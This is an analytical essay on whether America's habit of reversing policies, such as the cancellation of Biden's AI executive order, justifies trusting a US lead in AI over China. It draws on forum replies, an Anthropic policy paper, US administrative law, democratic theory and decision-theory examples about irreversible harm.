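# Policy reversals in a democracy as a reason to trust an American lead in AI

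## The argument and the terms it depends on

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023. President Donald Trump cancelled it in January 2025, on the first day of his second term.

American politics produces many policy reversals like this one, in which a government cancels or turns round its own policy or its predecessor's. Some people who follow the AI competition between the United States and China count these reversals in America's favour. They argue that voters can replace their leaders and leaders can drop policies that aren't working, so a country like this can still recover from a bad start with a dangerous technology. They conclude that everyone is safer with an American AI lead than with a Chinese one. An American lead here means a period in which US companies, under US law, build the most capable AI systems and China trails. Others see the same record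 as a reason for doubt, because the US kept its AI safety order for less than fifteen months.

### The premises, and where the replies land

People seldom write the argument out in full. In steps, it runs:

1. US policy on AI changes when the country's leaders change or when the evidence changes.
2. Some of these changes correct errors.
3. Autocracies, China's included, correct their errors less often, or later.
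4. There is time to correct errors about AI before the harm becomes permanent.
5. So an American lead in AI deserves more trust than a Chinese one.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Premise 2 is also easy to accept, but "some" makes it a weak claim. A government that reversed its policies by tossing a coin would correct some errors, but it would also discard some policies that were working. The conclusion requires that reversals do more good than harm, which premise 2 doesn't establish.

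Critics of policy volatility (how often and how far policy changes, whatever the reason) point to this gap. They accept premise 1 but draw the opposite conclusion. Careful oversight of AI requires testing staff who stay in their jobs and rules that companies expect to last, and these critics argue that constant change weakens both, even when each change looks sensible by itself.

The other main reply targets premise 4. Some developments in AI cannot be undone, so a government may see its mistake but change its policy too late. Whether that happens depends on how long a correction takes compared with the time left before the harm is permanent. This reply is consistent with premises 1 to 3, so listing more American reversals does not answer it.

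Premise 3 is a comparison, so it depends on China's record as much as on America's. If Beijing drops failed policies about as readily as Washington does, premises 1 and 2 give no reason to prefer an American lead. The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that the United States will keep its ability to correct itself while it holds the lead.

### Who makes which case

Pieces of the argument appeared in April 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about advanced AI write. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025) asked why artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work) should be worse under the Chinese Communist Party than under the US government. The replies are opinions, most of them brief, and together they touch on every premise.

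Erich Grunewald wrote the highest-scoring reply, which set aside the question of whose values an AI system would have and gave two other reasons. First, censorship and state control of the media in China make it less likely that the world would hear about warning signs or reckless behaviour there. His example was the suppression of information about the origins of COVID. Second, the United States has more checks and balances, including voters with some influence, a free press, courts and nonprofit groups, any of which might improve regulation or stop somebody from using early AGI to concentrate power. Openness exposes errors, and checks and balances give people a way to act on them, so together they support premises 2 and 3. Another commenter objected that the top AI labs publish little wherever they are. That may be true, but it answers only part of Grunewald's point, which was also about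 what journalists can print.

Grunewald added that the choice is usually between China reaching AGI six to twelve months after the US and China reaching it three to six months after, and rarely between American and Chinese AGI. If he's right, the lead is a matter of months, which leaves little time for an election to correct policy.

Jackson Wagner came closest to the full argument. He wrote that a lot can change in a democracy every four years, and that America would get a couple of chances to change direction radically before anyone settles the long-term future, while China might get none. A commenter called Afterimage, who isn't American, also considered the electoral calendar but was much gloomier. Afterimage thought the best argument for America was that somebody much more ethical would replace Trump in under four years. That gave America the edge, but it was "not a hopeful situation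 if powerful AI appears in the next 4 years." If premises 1 to 3 hold, an American lead might be the better of two bad options and still not be safe.

Others in the thread doubted the premises. Mitchell_Porter proposed that each system has its own remedy for an unpopular dictator, with American individuals voting him out and the Chinese masses forcing the party back on track. This challenges premise 3 and can be tested against the historical record. The commenter sanyer disputed the unstated premise, arguing that whichever group controlled a vastly superhuman AI would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in its own country, and that democratic checks would fail. Thane Ruthenis thought that the case for America had perhaps held under earlier administrations, which might have kept behaving democratically out of inertia, but that it failed for the present one, which was much more willing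 to push the limits of what's allowed.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a much longer case for an American lead in its policy paper *2028* (2026). The case is about values and rules and has almost nothing to do with correction. The paper describes two futures, one with democracies far ahead in AI and one with China level or nearly so. Anthropic argues that the political system in which the most advanced AI appears will shape the norms for its use, and it wants that responsibility to rest with "democratically elected governments". The danger it describes at most length is repression. Authoritarian rulers have always needed human enforcers, and powerful AI may remove that need.

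In the paper, Anthropic does not argue that elections, courts or a change of government would catch mistakes in American AI policy. It comes near the subject in two places. It expects a neck-and-neck race to make governments reluctant to regulate, and a large lead to give democracies "critical breathing room" for setting rules. This is relevant to premise 4 because it is a claim about having more time, though not about using that time to undo errors. Anthropic also lists "resilience", which includes good policymaking during the economic transition, as one front of the competition, but says the essay won't focus on it.

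Where policy change does come up in the paper, it is often a threat. Anthropic credits the American advantage in computing power partly to decisive action across three successive administrations, and hopes to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. In its bad scenario, one of the things that helps China catch up is a loosening of export controls, the US rules that limit which advanced chips companies may sell, and to whom. So a reader persuaded by Anthropic reaches the conclusion, step 5, without using premises 1 to 4. (Anthropic also has a commercial stake in it: several of the policies it recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors.)

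The values case is only as good as the elected government of the day, which Thane Ruthenis distrusts. The correction case was supposed to avoid this weakness, since its appeal is that a country can survive some bad leaders. But the timing makes the two cases awkward to combine, because Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028, before the next president takes office in January 2029.

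In Washington, people have mostly used the idea of an American lead for other purposes. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, traces how technology companies have used the race with China to argue for military contracts and against regulation. David Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI, also used the race to justify a policy reversal, the cancellation of Biden's order. He said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same." The argument in the numbered list instead uses reversals to justify winning the race.

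### Revisable, reversible, and a test for correction

A decision is revisable if the body that made it, or that body's successor, can lawfully change it. Biden's order was revisable, and his successor revoked it with one signature. Effects are reversible if people can undo them without too much expense or harm. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). If a later president dislikes the phrase, agencies can undo the change simply by editing their websites again.

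A decision can be revisable even when its effects aren't reversible. Suppose a government allows companies to release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and forbids it a year later. People will still have the copies they downloaded, and they can remove any safeguards the developer built in. The fact that America can always change the law, which defenders of premise 4 sometimes point out, shows only that the decision is revisable.

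Premise 2 depends on a different distinction, between self-correction and oscillation. Self-correction is a reversal that responds to a sign of error, while oscillation is a series of reversals that follow who holds office rather than any sign of error. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a legal introduction from the Congressional Research Service (Congress's own research staff), gives a clear example of oscillation. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered most federal contractors to post notices telling employees that nobody could require them to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked that in January 2009. Each of the three later presidents acted within a month of taking office, and each reversed a decision by a president of the other party.

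A possible example of self-correction came in June 2026. The Trump administration, which had begun by removing federal requirements on AI developers, asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, described the change as sharp, and it happened under the same president. It also followed a sign of trouble. In April, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help, to selected partners only. The new framework was partly about giving security agencies early access to models with such skills. The order of events doesn't prove that the model prompted the change, though, and the framework only partly addresses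 the problem. It is voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that it gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

A reversal counts as correction only if a sign of error came first and the new policy answers it, whichever party made it. Requiring the sign to come first excludes reasons that people find afterwards. Sacks cited the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as proof that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's order, but DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the cancellation, so R1 can hardly have prompted it. The test gives no credit for foresight, so a government that drops a bad policy before anything goes wrong fails it. A government can also pass the test by responding to a real error with a policy that turns out worse.

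### The legal instruments, and how to undo them

How easily a government can reverse a policy depends on the policy's legal form. An executive order is the easiest to undo. It stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but the next president can normally revoke it at once, for any reason, without consulting Congress or the courts. The main exception, according to Richards, is when Congress has written an order's terms into a statute, as it did with a set of sanctions on Russia. The president must then follow whatever procedure the statute lays down. Congress can also cancel an order that rests on powers it delegated, but it would usually need enough votes to override a veto, and one study that Richards cites found that Congress had modified fewer than 4% of executive orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* quotes a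 counselor to George W. Bush who described one order as something that future presidents would "have to repeal or live with". It also notes that many candidates promise "day one" actions and that their teams may draft the orders before they take office. A reversal drafted during a campaign could still respond to a sign of error, but its timing would depend on the election.

Undoing a rule made by a federal agency takes more work. Bowers and Sheffner (2021), in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, explain that an agency generally has to repeal a rule by the same steps it took to make one. It publishes a proposal, invites and considers public comments, and publishes a final version, which usually takes effect at least 30 days later. Opponents can then go to court. The agency must show that the new policy fits the underlying statute and rests on good reasons, address any earlier factual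 findings that point the other way, and consider the interests of people who relied on the old rule. But an agency can skip the comment stage for "good cause", and a new administration can withdraw rules that the Federal Register hasn't yet published. Congress can also overturn a rule through a fast-track procedure under the Congressional Review Act.

Of all the instruments, agency rules come closest to having the test for correction built into the law, because an agency changing a rule has to give reasons and address the evidence behind the old one. But the agency doesn't have to show that the old policy failed, as long as it believes the new one is better.

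Only a new statute can change an existing one, and passing it takes both houses of Congress and either the president's approval or enough votes to override his veto. Trump's order on "super intelligence," for example, could tell agencies what to call the technology, but it could not change the legal definition of artificial intelligence, which is set by statute. According to Arnold & Porter, the most the order could do about that definition was start a 60-day process to draft new wording for Congress to consider.

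A president cannot directly undo state laws. A state's own legislature can repeal them, Congress can override them, and courts can strike them down. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against freezing state AI laws for ten years. That December, according to Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"*, Trump signed an order against state regulation of AI that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws, with an exception for child protection. The task force can sue, but a state law it challenges stays in effect until a judge rules against the law.

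A company can stop complying with a voluntary accord without any law being repealed. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the work. Trump called it morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). In early December the companies and the White House agreed that the companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027; CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that they "will aim" to have the committee meet by then too. The accord may acquire some force without any new law, since Arnold & Porter's lawyers think such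 commitments can come to define reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

Voluntary arrangements can also be hard for outsiders to judge. In August 2026 several of the same companies agreed with the White House on a framework for government review of frontier models, but the text stayed private (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Without the text, outsiders can't check whether the new policy addresses the earlier error.

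## Political theory: why democracies are thought to correct their mistakes

Under American law, a new president can cancel a good order as easily as a bad one. Anyone who expects reversals to do more good than harm therefore needs a reason to think that democracies notice and respond to their errors. Political theorists have offered several reasons, and one of the earliest theorists to do so also stated the main objection.

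### Tocqueville's privilege and its condition

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat, travelled around the United States in 1831 and 1832 and published the first part of *Democracy in America* in 1835. The wording of its best-known line on this subject varies by translation. In James Schleifer's (Tocqueville 2010), Americans enjoy the privilege of being able "to make mistakes that can be corrected." In an older translation, they commit faults "which they may afterward repair". Harvey Mansfield's version has "repairable mistakes", the source of the title of *Repairable Mistakes*, an essay on the blog Knowledge Problem.

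The line occurs twice, in chapters 5 and 6 of the book's second part (chapter 6 is chapter 14 in editions that number the chapters continuously). In chapter 5, Tocqueville first says that a democracy can learn the truth only by experience, and that "many peoples cannot wait for the results of their errors without perishing." He concludes from this that the Americans have a privilege, because they have time that other peoples lack. He doesn't promise it to every country that adopts democracy. Chapter 6 makes the condition explicit. Tocqueville thinks democracy, despite its flaws, is the best government for a society that can survive the passing effects of bad laws because of nature or its constitution. Premise 4 of the argument about AI, that there is time to correct errors before the harm becomes permanent, applies the same condition to a new technology.

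Tocqueville thought Americans could take time to correct their mistakes partly because of geography. The United States had no powerful neighbours and, in his judgment, hadn't fought a serious war since independence. He guessed that a democratic country surrounded by despotic ones would be richer than they were after a century, but would have risked conquest several times along the way. The distance that gave Americans of the 1830s time to repair bad laws doesn't give anyone extra time to deal with an AI system built in California.

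Tocqueville also thought that democracies were "decidedly inferior" in foreign affairs, because they find it hard to settle on one plan and stick to it, or to prepare measures in secret and wait for the results. Keeping a lead over China for years seems to require that kind of persistence, since several presidents in a row would have to maintain export controls. His work therefore gives much more reason to expect the United States to correct its mistakes at home than to keep a long lead in AI.

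Tocqueville's reasons for expecting democracies to correct their mistakes are mostly about interests. The majority can be wrong, he says, but it cannot have an interest against itself, so a democracy generally contains no powerful group that benefits from keeping a mistake in place. Bad officials hold office briefly, and their rivals have good reason to expose them. The claim about interests is the weakest part of his argument. A company that profits from a failed policy has an interest in keeping it, and technology companies have already used the race with China to argue against regulation. An interest also blocked the tax on brandy that Tocqueville says Americans couldn't pass, though in that case it was the majority's own taste for drink.

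Tocqueville saw the ability to change policies as an advantage, but he thought constant change was harmful, so critics of policy volatility can quote him too. He wrote that even if American laws were good, their frequency would still be a great evil, and he believed that laws lasted less time in America than anywhere else in the world. He had also seen existing institutions suffer when public attention moved on. Reformers won support for new prisons that would improve the prisoners, and the public built them with enthusiasm. Meanwhile, everyone forgot the old prisons, which still held many inmates, and discipline there collapsed.

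### Removing rulers and revising laws

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher, made a more modest case for democracy in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He thought political philosophers should ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage, rather than who should rule, as they had since Plato. He called a government a democracy if people can remove it without bloodshed, for instance by a general election, and contrasted it with governments that people can remove only by a successful revolution. His argument doesn't require voters to be wise. The LessWrong commenter who hoped that somebody more ethical would replace Trump within four years was relying on the simplest form of this argument.

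A new government may cancel its predecessor's successes along with its failures, so removing a ruler doesn't necessarily correct policy and can make it oscillate. Popper preferred small, piecemeal reforms because when one goes wrong, the damage is limited and people can readjust without much difficulty. On this view, the ability to correct mistakes depends on the size of the step as well as the type of government, and a democracy that takes an enormous step gives up much of its advantage.

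In *Democracy and Legal Change* (2007), the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues that changing the law is a basic and attractive democratic activity. She criticises entrenchment clauses, which put part of the law beyond amendment, and argues that people have typically used them for strategic or even unjust purposes. For example, Article V of the US Constitution forbade any amendment before 1808 to the clause that protected the import of enslaved people.

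If each new president can cancel the last one's AI safety rules, one possible remedy is to entrench the rules so that nobody can cancel them. Schwartzberg's argument implies that this would also protect any mistakes in the rules. An ordinary statute would slow the reversals and mostly avoid this objection, because a later Congress could still repeal it.

### Learning from results

One classic argument that democracy gets things right in the first place is based on the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose voters decide independently between two options, and each voter has the same chance of being right, above 50%. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chances improve as the group grows. If each voter has a 55% chance, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 voters more than 99.9% of the time. But if each voter has only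 a 45% chance, the majority of a large group is almost certainly wrong. When few people understand a new technology, nobody knows whether voters' chances of being right about it are above or below 50%.

The theorem also describes a single vote, so it does not cover finding out afterwards that the majority was wrong. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes this kind of learning central in *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006). She compares the jury theorem with a theorem that a diverse group of problem solvers can do better than a group of the most able ones, and with the model she prefers, which comes from the American philosopher John Dewey.

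Dewey thought of a policy as something like an experiment, which people should revise when they see its effects. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) he compared citizens to people wearing shoes, who know best where the shoe pinches even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. Participedia's *Experimentalist Democracy* (2018) credits Dewey and Anderson with a method of government built on this idea, in which citizens and officials meet repeatedly to identify and deal with public problems.

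Anderson treats elections and protests as feedback from which a government can learn what its policies are doing. A free press and open dissent provide the same kind of information between elections. Her case study shows how this feedback can break down. Community groups that managed local forests in South Asia could lawfully change their rules whenever they liked, but they largely shut women out of their decisions. Women did much of the gathering of firewood and fodder, so the groups lost the knowledge of the people who would have noticed first that a rule wasn't working.

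In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls elections, courts and the press self-correcting mechanisms. He describes elections as a way for a country to admit a mistake and try something else, while courts and the press help correct mistakes between elections. He doesn't treat elections as a way to discover the truth, so his view is closer to Popper's than to Condorcet's.

### Five steps, and where each can fail

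These writers between them describe a correction in five steps:

1. Somebody notices that something has gone wrong.
2. The news reaches voters and officials.
3. They blame the policy for it.
4. The government changes the policy.
5. The people who wanted to keep the old policy accept the change.

A correction needs all five steps to succeed. If each had an independent 80% chance of success, the whole sequence would succeed only about a third of the time. Delays in reporting, assigning blame and acting all lengthen the correction lag, which is the time from the first public sign that a policy is failing to the day its replacement takes effect.

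Tocqueville thought democracies notice their errors by suffering from them. American statesmen told him that, with time, feeling the harm would teach the people what they needed, and he thought this was often true. This works for a tax that leaves people visibly poorer. But if a government stopped testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, nobody would feel any difference, and the policy would look like a success, until one of those models did serious damage.

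A democracy can also fail to correct an error because news of it does not spread. Tocqueville wrote that Americans spoke freely while the majority was undecided and went silent once it had made up its mind, because a writer who crossed it lost his friends and any hope of a political career. *Repairable Mistakes* points out that officials then hear only their own opinions. The usual evidence that news matters is the economist Amartya Sen's observation, reported in The Tablet (2014), that famines do not happen in democracies. But hunger is hard to hide from the people who suffer it, while much of the early evidence about a dangerous AI system is held by the company that built it. Many of the people an American lead would affect also live outside the United States, so they can complain but cannot vote in its elections.

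Even a public that knows about the harm may not connect it with the policy. Tocqueville thought that some peoples could not work out the cause of their miseries. His example was the Native American nations, though he ignored in that passage how much of their misery other people had caused. Popper's small steps would help, because someone who changes one thing at a time can see what the change did. AI policy rarely allows such clean comparisons. If a model helps criminals break into a hospital's computers, the company, the hospital, the current president and the previous one can all blame each other. Voters then have to judge all this with the same vote they use to judge taxes, wars and food prices.

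A democracy can fail to act on a problem even when everybody agrees about its cause. A man in Philadelphia told Tocqueville that cheap liquor caused nearly all crime in America. Tocqueville asked why legislators didn't tax brandy. The man answered that they had often considered it, but feared a revolt, and that those who voted for the tax would surely lose their seats. Elections are supposed to make politicians fix mistakes, but in this case they discouraged legislators from acting.

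Finally, the losers have to go along with the change. Tocqueville argued that American parties accept the rights of the majority because each hopes to be the majority one day, and that people put up with a bad law because they can regard it as temporary. This reason to accept defeat disappears when the effects are permanent, which is a problem for majority rule. Losers can also accept the other party's right to govern without accepting its policies, as the presidents who kept reversing one another's orders on union notices did.

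Harari's worry about AI concerns mainly the second and third steps. He fears that bots will flood public debate until citizens can no longer hear one another, and that governments and companies will rely on systems whose decisions nobody can explain, leaving citizens unable to tell whether a decision was wrong. He also warns that strongmen who want to escape correction often go after the courts and the press first. Parts of this forecast may not come true, but the argument for trusting an American lead assumes, without saying so, that the United States will keep its ability to correct itself while it leads. If Harari is right, AI would weaken that ability.

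### Runciman's confidence trap

David Runciman, a political theorist at Cambridge, accepts most of Tocqueville's account but draws a darker conclusion from it. *The Confidence Trap* (Runciman 2013) starts from the idea that democracies make more mistakes than other systems but also correct more of them, and that they do well in the long run even though they look terrible at any given moment. Runciman argues that living under such a system makes some people impatient, because the rewards never arrive when they want them, and others complacent, because things have always worked out before. Complacent democracies let debts and other long-term problems grow, trusting that they will adapt when things get bad enough. In a passage quoted in *Flirting with Disaster*, a review in the Journal of Democracy, Runciman compares this to a game of chicken, which is harmless until it goes wrong.

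Runciman tests the idea on seven crisis years, which Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Confidence Trap* lists as 1918, 1933, 1947, 1962, 1974, 1989 and 2008. The first shows the pattern best. In early 1918 many people in the Western democracies believed they were losing the First World War because they were democracies. The American journalist H. L. Mencken helped build a cult around the German general Erich Ludendorff, who could simply take decisions, while President Woodrow Wilson had to please voters. People expected Paris to fall. Then in the summer the war turned, and the democracies found they were going to win. Runciman argues that they had made more mistakes than Germany's military rulers but hadn't got stuck with them. The democracies had borrowed autocratic methods for the war and could give them up afterwards, but Germany's rulers could not try out democracy and then go back.

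The democracies now had a chance to build a safer world. Runciman argues that they had won because they were good at moving on from mistakes, and that they squandered this chance because they moved on from victory too. He describes democratic adaptability as good news for a country in trouble and "bad news when you are ahead."

Runciman's account of 1918 is awkward for anyone who wants to use adaptability as a reason to trust an American lead. If the 1918 pattern holds, American flexibility would help most after a disaster and least during a lead, when the country might have a few spare months to make AI safer. One shouldn't put too much weight on the case, however. Runciman himself calls his account "slightly cartoonish" and says that historians have many other explanations for the outcome of the war. His theory is also hard to prove wrong, because it uses the same trait to explain both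 the victory and the failure to use it.

Surviving a crisis does not necessarily teach a democracy how to avoid the next one. *Flirting with Disaster* argues that the democracies in Runciman's book survive by improvising, without learning much. This weakens Dewey's and Anderson's arguments more than Tocqueville's, because a democracy that improvises needs several tries and has to survive each failure. Runciman's comparison of 1933 with 2008 suggests another difficulty, which is that a smaller disaster may produce a smaller correction. In 2008 governments reacted early, partly because they remembered earlier crises, so things never became bad enough to dislodge the people whose system had failed. Runciman refuses to conclude that a bigger disaster would have been better, and calls that thought the ultimate form of complacency. A modest AI accident may therefore be too small to frighten governments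 into good policy, and by Runciman's reasoning it would be complacent to wish for a larger one.

The trap would defeat Tocqueville's claim if confidence in repair caused more harm than repair prevents, but Runciman's evidence can't establish that. The established democracies survived all seven of his crises, and he deliberately leaves out countries where democracy never took root, so his cases can't show how often overconfidence is fatal. He also still believes that democracies are better than autocracies at getting unstuck. After five years of work on the book, he described himself as only slightly more pessimistic than optimistic.

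Prospect's *Failure is seldom fatal* (2013) challenges the comparison by pointing out that Deng Xiaoping overturned Mao's economic policy without any election. The reviewer suggests that adaptability may depend less on how many people vote than on whether a country has another set of rulers and policies available. If so, a ruling party with real internal factions could also be somewhat adaptable, and premise 3 would hold only as a matter of degree. The reviewer also denies that democracies are fickle, citing the decade Americans spent fighting in Vietnam. That does show stamina, but it also shows a democracy taking a very long time to drop a failing policy.

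Tocqueville treated a democracy's ability to survive bad laws as something that nature or a constitution supplies. Runciman limits this claim. In his account, people use that ability up, because each successful repair encourages them to leave the next problem until later. Tocqueville may have foreseen this. According to a review of *The Confidence Trap*, Runciman says that Tocqueville himself feared confidence in democracy would prove to be a trap.

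The argument for an American lead can feed the same confidence. If officials in Washington come to believe that racing ahead is safe because America always corrects itself, they will see less reason to test a model before release or to settle on rules while the lead lasts. More of their errors will then be serious.

Runciman's strongest reason for doubt is that democracies may not have enough time to correct some mistakes. He says they usually had enough in past crises, but he gives two newer threats where they might not. The effects of climate change lag so far behind its causes that a democracy might recognize the danger 15 years too late. In the worst moments of 2008, governments had only hours to save the global economy, while the electoral cycle was still four years. AI could go wrong in either way. Volunteers could copy a dangerous open-weight model around the world within a day of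 its release, while the harm from losing a government's experienced testing staff might not become visible for years.

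## Decision theory: when a decision can be changed but its effects cannot

Tocqueville's reason for losers to put up with a bad law is that the law is temporary. That reason doesn't apply when the law's effects are permanent. In 1984 two German political scientists, Bernd Guggenberger and Claus Offe, edited a book on the limits of majority rule, *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie*, that made this an objection to majority rule itself.

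### Majorities and permanent decisions

Sociologist Georg Vobruba (2006), in *The Limits of Legitimation*, draws on Offe to explain when an outvoted minority will go along with the majority. Shared interests help, and it also helps if the minority isn't concentrated in one region. Like Tocqueville, Vobruba argues that a minority is more likely to accept a decision that it expects to be reversible. He distinguishes acceptance from subjugation, in which the minority gives in because resistance would be useless. The difference matters when the minority could leave.

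People who lose a vote on AI policy may not be able to escape its effects by leaving. A region that loses a vote on taxes can at least threaten to secede, but secession would not protect it from criminals who have copies of a dangerous open-weight model.

Andrae (2017), in *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität*, makes a similar point about political scientist Adam Przeworski's well-known claim that in a democracy "nothing is decided definitively". Andrae argues that the claim has substance only if people can undo the consequences of a decision as well as the rule itself. Some consequences are strictly irreversible. A country that has used nuclear power can close its reactors, but it still has to look after the waste for ten thousand years. (Offe used the same example, along with decisions about armaments.) Other consequences are irreversible in practice, because undoing them would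 cost more than a society is willing to pay. Andrae thinks these are more common and gives currency reforms as an example.

On Andrae's account, undoing a decision requires only reaching a state that people value as much as the original, not restoring exactly what was there before. So a government that dismisses its AI testing staff can undo the effect by hiring equally good people, if it can find them before it needs them. Publishing model weights is more like producing nuclear waste, because stopping doesn't remove what is already out there.

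Andrae also suggests that democratic politicians may make irreversible decisions deliberately, some to leave a legacy and others to limit what their successors can do. The economists Torsten Persson and Lars Svensson analysed the second motive in 1989, with Margaret Thatcher's reforms as one of their examples. A president who expects the next one to cancel his executive orders has a reason to choose measures that nobody can cancel, such as letting companies export chips or publish models. Frequent reversals could therefore make irreversible decisions more attractive, which would weaken the argument that reversals are a reason to trust an American lead in AI.

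### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why governments often discover this kind of problem late. When a technology is new, it's easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, other things have come to depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his cases was lead in petrol. By the time people worried seriously about it, manufacturers had designed engines around leaded fuel and oil companies had built refineries to make it.

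Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would solve this. He advised governments to assume they would be wrong and to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. A decision is corrigible if people can find out quickly and cheaply that it was a mistake, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and the remedy is quick and cheap. Popper's case for small reforms is similar, but Collingridge's conditions give a government something more definite to check before it acts.

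Collingridge's test also changes what someone arguing for an American lead has to show. Reversals of American policy are evidence that the country is willing to change course, but the test applies to each decision separately, and democracies and autocracies can both make corrigible and incorrigible choices. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, it could still withdraw access if something went wrong, whereas publishing the weights would have been incorrigible.

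Keeping a decision easy to correct can have drawbacks. A limited release delays the benefits for everybody else, and some dangers may appear only when millions of people use a system. Collingridge counted competition among the things that make a technology hard to change, and discussed the nuclear arms race, in which each side feared the consequences of stopping alone. The race with China supposedly makes an American lead necessary, but it could also make American decisions harder to correct.

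### The value of waiting

Economists have a way to measure what a government gives up when it does something irreversible. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered choices such as whether to log an ancient redwood forest. Keeping the forest leaves open the option of logging it later, while logging it is permanent. If people expect to learn more about what the forest is worth, keeping it has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of expected benefits leaves out. This is usually called option value, and it exists even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974).

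Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a powerful new kind of AI system. The numbers are invented. With probability 0.8 the system turns out well and the country gains 10. With probability 0.2 it turns out badly and the country loses 30. Allowing it now is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

That's more than zero, so a simple calculation favours going ahead. But suppose the government can wait for tests to show which case it is in. If the results are good, it allows the system and gains 8, because the delay loses some of the benefit. If they are bad, it refuses and loses nothing. The expected value of waiting is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, more than three times that of going ahead immediately.

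Now suppose the government could undo a bad choice, so that the total loss was 5 instead of 30. Acting now would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, which is better than waiting. This is a point in favour of self-correction, because a country that can undo its mistakes has less reason to wait. In this example, acting now is better as long as the total loss from a bad choice is less than 8.

However, the loss falls to 5 only if the government undoes the effects. If it changes the law after the damage is done, the loss is still 30 and acting now is still worth 2. The government also can't be certain of reacting in time. If the probability that it does is *q*, acting now is worth 2 + 5*q*, which exceeds the 6.4 from waiting only when *q* is above 0.88. If *q* were only about a third, as in the earlier example of a correction in five steps, acting now would be worth about 3.6. So a country could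 be much better than its rivals at correcting errors and still gain more by waiting.

There are two main objections to waiting. The first is that waiting helps only if somebody learns something in the meantime. If nobody is testing the system, the government loses the benefits for longer. The second is that a small trial would be better than either waiting or full deployment if only real use will reveal the danger.

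The other objection is that China may not wait. If a Chinese company builds the same system, Americans could suffer some of the harm anyway. In the example, waiting is still better than acting now unless that harm reaches 22 of the original 30. But waiting also loses its advantage if a rival takes so much of the market that the delayed gain falls from 8 to 2.5. So whether to wait depends on how far behind the rival is. A lead lets a country delay without suffering these losses, which is close to what Anthropic means by "breathing room". The country benefits only if it is willing to use some of its lead to find out what could go wrong.

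### Correction lag and window

Correcting a policy can prevent permanent harm only if the correction takes less time than the harm takes to become permanent, counting from the first public sign that the policy is failing. A later sign leaves less time to act. If the first sign is the permanent harm itself, no government can act in time.

A second invented example shows how much timing can matter. A bad AI policy carries a 5% chance of permanent harm each year and a good one carries a 1% chance, with each year's risk independent of the others. If a country keeps the bad policy for ten years, the chance of permanent harm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%. If it switches to the good policy after four years, the ten-year chance is 23.3%, of which 18.5 percentage points come from the first four years.

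This comparison supports the argument for an American lead. Correction cuts the ten-year risk from 40.1% to 23.3%, and the calculation does not require voters to choose well the first time. But most of the remaining risk comes from the four years before the switch, so the benefit depends heavily on how soon the country corrects its error. Switching after two years would have cut the ten-year risk to 16.7%.

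The results look worse for a country that switches between policies. If it has the bad policy for four years and then, after a different party takes office, the good one for four, its chance of permanent harm over the eight years is 21.8%. The chance is the same if the good policy comes first. A country that keeps a mediocre policy throughout, with a 2.5% yearly risk, has an 18.3% chance. The steady country does better as long as its yearly risk is below about 3%.

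That supports the critics of policy volatility, and the example may even understate the risk of oscillation, because it assumes that the good policy works perfectly from its first day. If staff turnover and uncertainty among companies raised that policy's yearly risk from 1% to 2%, the eight-year figure would be 24.9%. Defenders of reversals can reply that a government that never changes course may have settled on the bad policy instead of the mediocre one, and eight unbroken years of the bad policy would give 33.7%. Oscillation protects against being stuck with the worst policy, but it means giving up the good policy about half the time.

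The analysis so far assumes that policy can still affect the outcome for eight or ten years. That period could be shorter, perhaps because dangerous models have spread so widely that new rules would make no difference. The table gives the chance of permanent harm up to the point when policy can no longer affect the outcome.

| Window closes after | Country that never corrects | Country that corrects after four years |
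|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 5 years | 22.6% | 19.4% |
| 8 years | 33.7% | 21.8% |
| 10 years | 40.1% | 23.3% |

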